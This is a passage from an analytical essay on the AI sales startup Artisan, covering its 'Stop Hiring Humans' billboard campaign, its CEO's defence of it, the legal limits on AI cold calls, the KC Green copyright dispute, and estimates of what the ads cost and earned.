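A bigger problem is the number of jobs. Phone contacts make up about 39% of the median rep's activities. If software took over the rest, and each activity took about the same time, one rep could make roughly two and a half times as many calls. A company that wanted no more calls than before would then need four reps instead of ten. This is only a rough estimate, because the activities don't really take equal time. But the number of beginners' jobs would hold steady only if companies wanted far more cold calls than they make now and people kept answering them.

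Carmichael-Jack makes this worse in the August version of the essay, where he predicts that one human rep supported by Ava will outperform "most companies' entire BDR team". If he is right, most companies could manage with one BDR, so the training would still exist but very few people would get it.

### Do customers' teams grow?

Carmichael-Jack has a reply to that arithmetic. Companies, he says, should use AI to get five times the output from the team they have, not the same output from a fifth of the team. He writes that every customer he has watched had "more humans on the GTM team a year in, not fewer". (GTM stands for "go-to-market" and covers everyone involved in selling and marketing a product.)

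In the essay, he names four customers: the payments company SumUp, the meal-delivery service CookUnity, the question-and-answer site Quora and the events group Informa. He says the largest deployment runs Ava alongside more than 1,000 human reps, which shows that a large employer has bought the software. He gives no earlier headcounts, so readers can't tell whether that employer had more or fewer reps a year before.

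Even if it were accurate, the claim would make Artisan look better than it should. It leaves out customers who gave up on Ava within a year, and struggling companies are more likely to cancel software. It also counts the whole "GTM team", a much wider group than BDRs, so a company could stop hiring BDRs, add marketers and still count as growing. SaaStr's sales team shrank, so "every" is true only if SaaStr wasn't among the customers Carmichael-Jack was watching.

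Elsewhere he points out that Ava's designers, engineers and customers are human, as are the prospects who receive the emails. "There is no version of this where the humans go away," he writes. But his list doesn't include BDRs, the workers critics were worried about.

### Can AI legally make a cold call?

Carmichael-Jack gives two reasons for leaving phone calls to people. He says AI is not good at connecting with a stranger "and probably shouldn't be", and that "legally, AI can't cold call people at all".

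The legal claim is nearly right for mobile phones and home lines in the United States. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans sales calls to them in "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person has agreed beforehand. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, and its rules have required written agreement for sales calls. A seller making a cold call will almost never have that agreement. The recipient of an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

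"At all" is an overstatement, though, because the federal consent rule doesn't cover ordinary business landlines, an obvious target for a company selling to other companies. Some states have stricter laws. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, trial courts have also been free to disagree with the commission's reading of the act. A cautious company might still avoid AI cold calls, because lists of business contacts mix office numbers with mobiles and each mistake could cost $500.

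The two reasons also have different consequences. If AI shouldn't make these calls, people will keep the work whatever happens to the law, but if the law is the main obstacle, the work is safe only until Congress or the courts change the rules. Artisan seems to have no general objection to software persuading buyers, since it has an AI account executive, Aria.

### Sanders's question and universal income

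Senator Bernie Sanders had asked on X how displaced workers would survive without jobs or income. IBTimes UK printed the question in May 2026, but it is almost certainly older. *The new rage bait* (Murray, 2025), an article in the craft magazine Garland dated 21 November 2025, already describes Sanders using the campaign to attack the morals of technology founders, so he had probably asked the question at least five months before the essay.

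The essay contains the closest thing to an answer that Artisan has given Sanders, though it doesn't mention him. Carmichael-Jack calls for a universal income generous enough to let people turn down harmful jobs and still pay the rent, and dismisses smaller payments as "fight-over-scraps UBI" (universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work). He also favors a three- or four-day working week "when society is ready for it".

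Carmichael-Jack doesn't say how large the income should be or who would pay for it. An income that covers rent in San Francisco or New York, say $30,000 a year, would cost about $8 trillion a year if paid to each of roughly 270 million American adults. That is more than the federal government now spends in total. Taxes could recover much of it from people with good salaries, but the policy would still require one of the largest tax rises in American history. He writes that companies like his have a responsibility to "advocate for the policy", but he doesn't commit Artisan to paying for any of it or to backing a particular bill.

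His answer to Sanders is therefore that displaced workers should live on a payment that doesn't exist yet. The two men are closer on working hours. Sanders introduced a bill in March 2024 to shorten the standard week to 32 hours without loss of pay, and Carmichael-Jack writes that the gains from AI should bring "more time for people, not more output for companies". But a few paragraphs earlier in the essay, he tells companies to get five times the output from their existing teams.

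*The Sequence* treats the proposal as an admission, arguing that someone who expected displaced workers to find better jobs wouldn't ask for universal income "to manage the transition". This is a fair objection to the claim that customers' teams always grow, because growing teams would leave few people needing support. Carmichael-Jack could reply that he meant AI in general and not Ava, and a person can reasonably want a safety net for an outcome he thinks unlikely. But he writes that the transition will be "uneven and politically ugly", so he evidently expects some people to lose out.

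The same critic points out that American companies moved a lot of outbound sales work to cities such as Lagos, Nairobi and Manila before anyone automated it, and that an American universal income would do nothing for the workers there. The essay doesn't address this. *The Sequence* also attributes to Artisan a forecast that AI will displace up to 600,000 American jobs in five to ten years. It cites no source, and the number doesn't appear in the August version of Carmichael-Jack's essay, so the forecast deserves little weight.

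### "My pipeline is on fire"

On the weekend the essay came out, a cartoonist accused Artisan of stealing his work. KC Green drew the 2013 comic in which a dog sits in a burning room with a cup of coffee and says, "This is fine." The image became one of the internet's most familiar jokes about ignoring a disaster. Artisan's version showed the dog among the flames with the words "My pipeline is on fire" and told readers to "Hire Ava the AI BDR". (A salesperson's pipeline is the set of deals in progress.)

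Carroll reports in *The Artist Who Created the “This Is Fine” Dog Is Furious* that Green found out about the ad after Daniel Radosh, a writer, saw it in the subway and posted a photograph on Bluesky, doubting that Green had approved it. Green replied that he had agreed to nothing and that the image had been "stolen like AI steals". He asked people to "vandalize it if and when you see it". New Yorkers had already been talking for a year about tearing down Artisan's ads, and Green, who had a specific grievance, was now encouraging them.

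OECD's *AI Startup Accused of Stealing Artist's Work for Ad Campaign* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the affair to Sunday 3 May, which matches Carroll's account of Green's posts. The label "AI incident" is a little odd, because the complaint was about an advertiser copying a drawing. It is unclear whether anyone used AI to make the copy, and Green would have had the same complaint about an ad for any other product.

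Carroll thought Green had a "slam-dunk legal case", and it does look strong. Artisan's most likely defense would have been fair use, which allows some copying without permission. American courts are more willing to accept that defense when a parody comments on the work it borrows from, but the ad made no comment on Green's comic and used it to sell software. Even a strong case takes time and money, though, and Green complained about having to deal with the courts when he could have been drawing.

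Artisan and KC Green settled, according to ContentGrip's *This is fine artist KC Green reaches agreement with AI startup Artisan*. Artisan removed the ads featuring Green's character from New York and San Francisco, and Green deleted his original post. ContentGrip doesn't date the agreement or say whether Artisan paid him.

Artisan gave way in this dispute, as it had not during the earlier anger over the billboards. It had answered death threats and torn posters with more publicity, but this complaint came from one person with a legal claim. The dispute also damaged the essay's case in a way Artisan can't have planned. Carmichael-Jack was telling readers that software should take over drudgery and leave people the work that needs a human, when Green had just discovered a copy of his drawing in an ad for that software.

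### "Fire Steve. Hire Ava."

Another subway ad contradicted the essay outright. LawSnap's *Artisan's "Fire Steve, Hire Ava" NYC subway ad sparks AI backlash* describes the ad, which shows a human employee called Steve beside Ava. Steve has texted "not coming in today sry", while Ava has booked 12 meetings and researched 1,269 prospects. The tagline is "Fire Steve. Hire Ava."

LawSnap, which summarizes legal news, says the ad appeared on 7 May and spread quickly on social media. This account is second-hand, and Artisan doesn't seem to have commented on the ad, but the ad is probably genuine. The details are specific, the ad with Green's dog shows that Artisan was advertising in the subway that week, and the joke about an unreliable employee closely resembles the 2024 lines about hangovers and Zoom cameras. Murray quotes a similar line from 2025, that Artisans "won't need a meeting with HR".

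LawSnap also reports that Carmichael-Jack defended the ad in his essay, but this is unlikely because the essay came out four or five days before the ad appeared.

According to the essay, the campaign was about work, not the people who do it. But the ad called for firing Steve, a person, because he is unreliable, and didn't suggest that his job is bad for him. "Stop hiring humans" had at least not called for firing existing employees. In the August version, Carmichael-Jack writes that customers "don't fire their BDRs and install Ava", though the ad told them to do almost exactly that.

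Artisan may have booked the subway space weeks earlier, before the essay was finished. That would explain the timing, but the company was still paying for ads with a different message when it published the essay. A commuter was also far more likely to see Steve than to read a 12-minute essay.

Even the ad's numbers are less impressive than they look. Twelve meetings from 1,269 prospects is a rate of just under 1%, and LawSnap's description of the ad gives no period for them. It would be remarkable if Ava booked all 12 on the day Steve stayed at home, but if it took her a month, she only slightly exceeded the median human rep's monthly quota of ten.

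The original slogan also drew new complaints that month. Business Today's *Not the abundance era we were promised* (2026) reports that the commentator Mario Nawfal posted about "Stop Hiring Humans" billboards in San Francisco and New York. He argued that companies had spent decades moving jobs overseas and were now replacing workers directly with AI.

### What changed in August

Artisan announced in August that it had retired the slogan and was hiring its first human BDR. Carmichael-Jack updated the essay to match and added "why we retired it" to its title.

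In May, while the slogan was still in use, Artisan said it "isn't a sentence about humans at large", as quoted by IBTimes UK. In August, Artisan said it "was never" one. The change of tense turned guidance on how to read the slogan into a claim about its whole history, which is harder to defend because the first campaign included the line "Hire Artisans, not humans".

Despite its new title, the essay hardly explains why Artisan retired the slogan. Carmichael-Jack writes that Artisan "outgrew its own slogan", but that both the slogan and the decision to hire a BDR were "the right call", and that the three words "still mean what they said". TitanX, a company that sells services for phone-based sales teams, calls the essay an "apology post", but he doesn't apologize for anything in it.

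Artisan may also have had more practical reasons to retire the slogan. Ava 2.0, released in late May, included a dialer for human reps, so Artisan needed customers who would keep hiring them. Tina Sang, the chief of staff, had talked about moving to something "more human-centric" as early as 2025. The slogan was also nearly two years old, and people on X were complaining that they had seen it before. Any of these would have been reason enough, but the essay doesn't give any of them as a reason for the change.

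In 2025 Artisan was trying to fill 22 vacancies, some of them in sales. If the August description of a "first human BDR" is accurate, those sales jobs were either for other work, such as closing deals, or BDR jobs that the company never filled. Artisan would also have followed its own slogan for BDR work since 2023, while hiring dozens of people for other jobs. The description may simply be good marketing, because "first human BDR" gets more attention than "sales vacancy".

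Under the plan, one person works the phone and Ava handles lists, emails, records and scheduling. Artisan promised to publish the results but didn't define what outperforming a whole team would mean. At the median quota, a team of five would aim for 50 meetings a month, so the new rep would need to book more than two every working day to match that. The rep would also have an advantage that few of Artisan's customers have, because after two years of billboards, many of the people who pick up the phone will already have heard of the company.

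### TitanX's objections

TitanX responded to the hiring announcement in a newsletter by Evan Dunn. He argued that a company has "falsified" its own statement if it says "stop hiring humans" and then hires one for the job its software was meant to replace.

Artisan was recruiting people throughout the campaign, so it never followed the slogan literally. The new hire is consistent with the narrower meaning the essay now gives the slogan, because the new BDR will make calls and leave the email to Ava. Dunn's objection is strongest against Artisan's claims about the BDR job as a whole, which fall between those two readings. One of its billboards in New York had told employers that their next BDR "isn't human", but Artisan's own next BDR is a person.

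Dunn also reported that one of Artisan's billboards was still up in Manhattan, around 10th Avenue and the 50s, and concluded that the essay was "a sham". A leftover billboard is weak evidence of that, because advertisers book space for weeks at a time and an old ad can stay up until the owner sells the spot again. Still, Artisan had taken down the ads with Green's dog in two cities when it had a legal reason to, and it could have done the same with this one if it had cared enough to pay for a replacement.

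His remaining criticism concerns Artisan's parallel dialer, which rings several numbers at once and connects the rep to whoever answers first. Dunn says Artisan criticizes rivals for allowing ten lines but allows three itself, and he thinks it should allow only one. In his account, dialing so many unchecked numbers makes phone networks flag the caller as spam, so fewer people answer and the rep has to dial even more. TitanX counts 61 dialers on the market, and 13 of the 14 launched since 2020 are parallel.

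Dunn has an obvious interest, since TitanX promotes checking numbers before calling them. He also admits that he helped build a parallel dialer at a company that no longer exists, so he knows the technology, but he gives no figures for how quickly answer rates fall. His argument does expose a tension in Carmichael-Jack's essay, which praises the cold call as a moment of human connection, because a machine that rings three strangers and keeps the first to answer treats them much as bulk email does.

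Dunn guesses that Artisan built the dialer because automated email was getting harder to deliver and customers wanted help with calls. He offers no evidence, but the guess is plausible and fits the timing of the slogan's retirement better than anything in the essay.

### "Be More Human"

In September, Artisan replaced "Stop Hiring Humans" with "Be More Human". *Dopo “Stop Hiring Humans”, Artisan cambia rotta*, published by the Italian advertising outlet Spot and Web on 11 September 2026, presents the change as a lesson in the difference between visibility and reputation.

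Other companies were already running ads that reassured people about AI. Six days earlier, Il Foglio had reported that Juicebox, which sells AI software for recruiters, was running digital billboards that read "Hire more humans". In July, the software company Notion had put up plain posters across the city that asked "AI Dread?" above a phone number that played comforting messages. Artisan's own billboards had helped create the demand for this reassurance, but the company began offering it later than most.

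The new slogan, "Be More Human," should fail if Carmichael-Jack is right about safe billboards. It may do better than Artisan's first mild slogans because people now know the company and the reversal is newsworthy. But without the company's name, the ad would be hard to tell from a dozen other AI ads.

Artisan doesn't appear to have changed its slogan again by early December. It also doesn't seem to have announced who got the BDR job or published any of the results it promised.

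## What the campaign earned and cost Artisan

In the August version of his essay, Carmichael-Jack wrote that the billboards in San Francisco and New York cost $2 million and generated "billions of impressions and millions in ARR" (annual recurring revenue). All figures for the campaign's results come from Artisan, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them.

Press coverage of the Series A put Artisan's total annual recurring revenue (ARR) at about $5 million in April 2025. Two job adverts give more recent totals. *Staff Frontend Engineer*, from before the launch of Ava 2.0, gives more than $8 million. *Growth*, an advert for a marketing job from just after the launch, gives more than $9 million in one paragraph and $9.5 million in another.

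| When Artisan gave the figure | What it measures | Figure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | Impressions | Tens of millions | Skokleska |
| Winter 2024–25 | New ARR, October and November 2024 | Over $2 million | Skokleska, BusinessCloud |
| Early 2025 | Impressions | Over 1 billion | BusinessCloud, Startups Magazine |
| April 2025 | Total ARR | About $5 million | Press coverage of the Series A |
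| Spring 2025 | Spending in Manhattan | Under $50,000 | IBTimes UK |
| Spring 2025 | Impressions from New York | Hundreds of millions | IBTimes UK |
| Before late May 2026 | Total ARR | Over $8 million | Artisan |
| Late spring 2026 | Total ARR | $9 million to $9.5 million | Artisan |
| August 2026 | Spending in San Francisco and New York | $2 million | Carmichael-Jack |
| August 2026 | Impressions | "Billions" | Carmichael-Jack |
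| August 2026 | ARR credited to the campaign | "Millions" | Carmichael-Jack |

The Manhattan ads of 2025 account for at most 2.5% of the $2 million. Artisan hasn't published a breakdown of the rest, which presumably includes the New York subway ads of May 2026. At the highest price Il Foglio reports, $2 million would rent one of San Francisco's best billboard sites for eight months.

### Fifty million or a billion

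In an article on Artisan's summer 2025 ads in London, BusinessCloud says the San Francisco campaign got 50 million online impressions. It also quotes a LinkedIn post that puts the number at over a billion, without commenting on the difference.

Artisan hasn't explained how it counted impressions. Publicists often credit an article with the whole monthly audience of the site that published it. Counted that way, 300 articles on sites with 3.5 million monthly readers would produce a billion impressions, even if hardly anyone opened them. Counting views of individual posts gives much lower numbers. Artisan's photograph of its conference booth, one of the campaign's biggest hits on Reddit, got "millions of impressions", according to Startups Magazine. If that meant five million, Artisan would have needed 200 such posts to reach a billion. The tens of millions in the earliest reports are a more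 believable count of how many times people saw the ads.

The claim about brand recognition has even less evidence behind it. Carmichael-Jack said that 70% of the new people he met in San Francisco knew of Artisan, up from about 5%. This was his impression of the people he met, many of whom probably work in technology. The LinkedIn post presented it as a rise in "brand recognition" across San Francisco, as if it came from a survey. He also said that Ahrefs, a company that tracks web searches, had ranked Artisan second among AI companies for growth in searches for its name. That claim relies on outside data, but like the 197% rise in searches, it measures growth, which looks more impressive when a company starts small.

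### Where the $2 million in new revenue came from

The claim of more than $2 million in new ARR is plausible in itself. Artisan had more than 300 customers by the summer of 2025 and about $5 million of ARR, so the average customer paid roughly $17,000 a year. At that price, $2 million would come from about 120 new customers. If the "thousands" of sales meetings Carmichael-Jack mentioned were 2,000, about 6% would have led to a sale.

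The timing is a bigger problem, because Artisan booked this revenue in October and November 2024, but most of the news coverage came in December. Il Foglio reports that the first billboards got no response. The famous Reddit photograph came from a booth at a conference held in the last days of October. *TechCrunch Disrupt* (2024), a blog post dated 30 October by the public relations firm Bospar, describes people taking pictures of Artisan's giant purple sign whenever the writer passed, though "not many stuck around" to learn about the product. Companies also usually take weeks to approve a software purchase.

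So the outrage can't explain much of October's revenue, and it probably explains only part of November's. It could have brought in more customers from December onward, but Artisan hasn't published a separate figure for those months. Carmichael-Jack called October and November the company's "biggest months ever", but that is weaker evidence than it sounds because a steadily growing startup sets a new record almost every month.

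Later reports linked the same $2 million to other events. IBTimes wrote that Artisan had earned it since the Times Square billboard went up, but Carmichael-Jack had announced the figure months before then, so a reader of both accounts could easily have counted the money twice.

Artisan's growth also seems to have slowed after that autumn. It added about $1 million of new ARR a month in October and November 2024, but its total ARR rose by only $4–4.5 million between April 2025 and late spring 2026, or about $300,000 a month. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because only the second accounts for cancellations. Either new sales slowed after the first campaign, many customers left, or both.

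### How long the ads would take to pay for themselves

Suppose $2 million of advertising brought in $2 million of ARR. This is a simplification, because the revenue figure is from autumn 2024 and the spending runs into 2026. The ads pay for themselves out of gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of the service. For Ava, those costs include the language model, contact data and customer support. Artisan publishes neither its gross margin nor its cancellation rate, so both are assumptions here.

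At a 70% gross margin, $2 million of ARR produces $1.4 million of gross profit a year, or about $117,000 a month. If every customer stays, Artisan recovers the $2 million in just over 17 months.

If a third of the remaining customers leave each year at a steady rate, gross profit is about $1.15 million in the first year and $770,000 in the second. That leaves Artisan about $80,000 short after two years, which it recovers during the 26th month. If the departures stop after the first year, Artisan recovers the full amount in about 23 months.

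| Gross margin | Every customer stays | A third leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 months | 49 months |
| 70% | 17 months | 26 months |
| 80% | 15 months | 21 months |

Of these times, only the four years at a 50% margin might be alarming for a startup with $25 million of new funding. But the calculations leave out the cost of the salespeople who closed the deals, and they treat every sale as a result of the ads.

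The second assumption matters a lot. At a 70% margin, with a third of customers leaving each year, these customers would produce about $3.45 million of gross profit before the last one left. The ads would have to have caused at least 58% of the sales to break even, so they would never pay for themselves if Artisan would have won half of these customers anyway.

### Why nobody can separate the ads from everything else

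Artisan changed a lot while the campaign was running. In his Series A announcement of April 2025, Carmichael-Jack introduced new senior engineers, along with features that identified anonymous website visitors and revived old leads. He also promised a pricing plan under which customers would pay only for results such as conversations and meetings, which a sales manager nervous about AI would find easier to accept than a fixed subscription. The market for AI sales software was also growing, which would have brought Artisan some customers even with dull advertising.

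These causes also affected one another. The billboards may have helped Artisan raise money by making it famous, and the money paid for engineers, salespeople and more billboards. Even a complete list of what each customer liked about Ava wouldn't show how many would have bought it without the ads.

Artisan could have estimated the effect of the billboards much better with an experiment. It could have paired similar cities, tossed a coin to decide which city in each pair got billboards, and compared new revenue from companies in both groups before and after the billboards went up. If revenue had risen by 60% in cities with billboards and by 40% in the others, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, because new funding, better software and a growing market would have affected both groups about equally.

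Even this would have underestimated the effect, because Artisan wanted photographs of the ads to spread online, where sales managers in cities without billboards could also see them. Artisan could partly correct for this by asking every new customer how they first heard of the company and comparing its growth with that of similar startups over the same months. In its Growth advert, Artisan asks for someone who will "run constant experiments across every channel", but it hasn't published any such tests of its billboards.

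### Customers who stayed away

Companies can count the customers who mention an ad, but they rarely hear from people who ruled them out because of it. In London, Artisan advertised at Old Street Station, in a district full of technology companies, that Artisans don't "'WFH' from Ibiza" (work from home). Vasco Vaz Rodrigues, head of growth at the fraud-prevention company Trudenty, saw the ads while looking for software to automate outbound sales. "That tool won't be Artisan," he wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by BusinessCloud.

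He was the kind of buyer Artisan wanted, so his reaction matters more than another angry Reddit comment, and it undercuts the defense that the ads annoyed only people who were never going to buy. But he is one person. Artisan would have had to lose about 120 average customers like him to cancel out the $2 million, and nobody knows how many it lost.

BusinessCloud also quotes Andrew Tindall, an executive at System1, which tests how viewers respond to ads. He called the campaign the most tone-deaf ad he had seen, but didn't cite a test.

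There is little evidence that the campaign made large companies turn Artisan away. Tina Sang's team had trouble getting its cakes into big firms, but the reasons she gave Gazetteer SF were practical and unrelated to the slogan. Some large companies may have avoided Artisan because of the campaign, but others, such as Informa, did not.

The death threats also did harm, more to the staff who received them than to the company. Artisan hasn't said whether it paid for extra security or whether anyone left. The company may have grown slowly. It had 35 employees and 22 vacancies in 2025, but the job adverts from around the launch of Ava 2.0 list a team of 37. The slogan may have put off applicants, or Artisan may have changed its plans. However, Y Combinator's company profile lists 50 people, though staff counts on such pages are often out of date.

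### Do people forget why they disliked a brand?

Karen Anne Wallach, a marketing professor at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, studies how exclusive language in advertising affects businesses. She told NPR that San Francisco's cryptic tech ads please an "in group" who understand them but alienate a much larger "out group". "Long term, you tend to remember that kind of negative branding," she said.

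Wallach's warning was about jargon rather than Artisan, but it may apply even more strongly to Artisan, because being told that employers should stop hiring you is worse than not understanding a billboard. There are signs that the bad reputation lasted. Gazetteer SF still called the campaign "infamous" about a year after it began, and KQED was still interviewing people about it in March 2026. But news organizations probably remember a local controversy longer than sales managers do.

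Research on bad publicity gives Artisan some support. *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity* (Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen, 2010) examined how *New York Times* reviews affected weekly sales of more than 200 hardcover novels. Bad reviews reduced sales by about 15% for established authors but increased them by about 45% for little-known ones. The paper also reports an experiment in which people read a review and said how likely they were to buy the book. A bad review of an unknown book put them off at first, but the effect faded after a delay, apparently because they remembered the title better than the criticism.

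If software buyers behave like book buyers, the slogan made more sense in 2024, when few people had heard of Artisan, than in 2026, when many had. The comparison is imperfect because the novelists who got bad reviews hadn't insulted their readers, and because a novel is a cheap purchase that one person decides to make. A company spending $17,000 a year on Ava will probably look Artisan up first and find the old controversy. Several colleagues may also have a say, and one of them may remember the billboards.

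Dahl, Frankenberger and Manchanda (2003), in *Does It Pay to Shock?*, tested deliberate provocation more directly by showing university students different posters about preventing HIV. The shocking poster attracted more attention and was easier to remember than posters that relied on fear or information. That supports Carmichael-Jack's belief that safe ads go unnoticed. It is weaker evidence about whether people will buy from a company that offends them, since the poster was meant to protect the students who saw it.

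Another AI company, Friend, bought attention in much the same way. Fortune (2025) reports that within days people covered the subway posters for its AI pendant with graffiti, including "Surveillance capitalism" and "AI doesn't care if you live or die". Friend took a bigger risk than Artisan because it sells to the public, so any of those angry passengers could have been a customer.

### Artisan's case for being noticed

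Sang told Gazetteer SF that the campaign was necessary because the market was full of similar AI startups using the same buzzwords. She said it had brought "a direct upshoot" in potential customers contacting Artisan. Skokleska quotes Carmichael-Jack calling the market "hyper-competitive". On LinkedIn he described his tactics as "shameless marketing", according to Creative Bloq.

This defense is reasonable for the first campaign, because Artisan's mild slogans had failed and an unknown startup has little reputation to lose. It is weaker for the later ads, because Artisan was no longer unknown by spring 2025. The company evidently still liked the approach in 2026, since it asked for more "bold stunts" in the Growth advert and gave the billboards as its example. Artisan retired the slogan about two months later.

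The argument also shows that Artisan needed attention, but not that it had to insult workers to get it. It is an awkward argument for Artisan to make, because the company sells software that is supposed to find customers by writing to strangers, yet the sales success it has publicized most came from billboards that got customers to contact Artisan.
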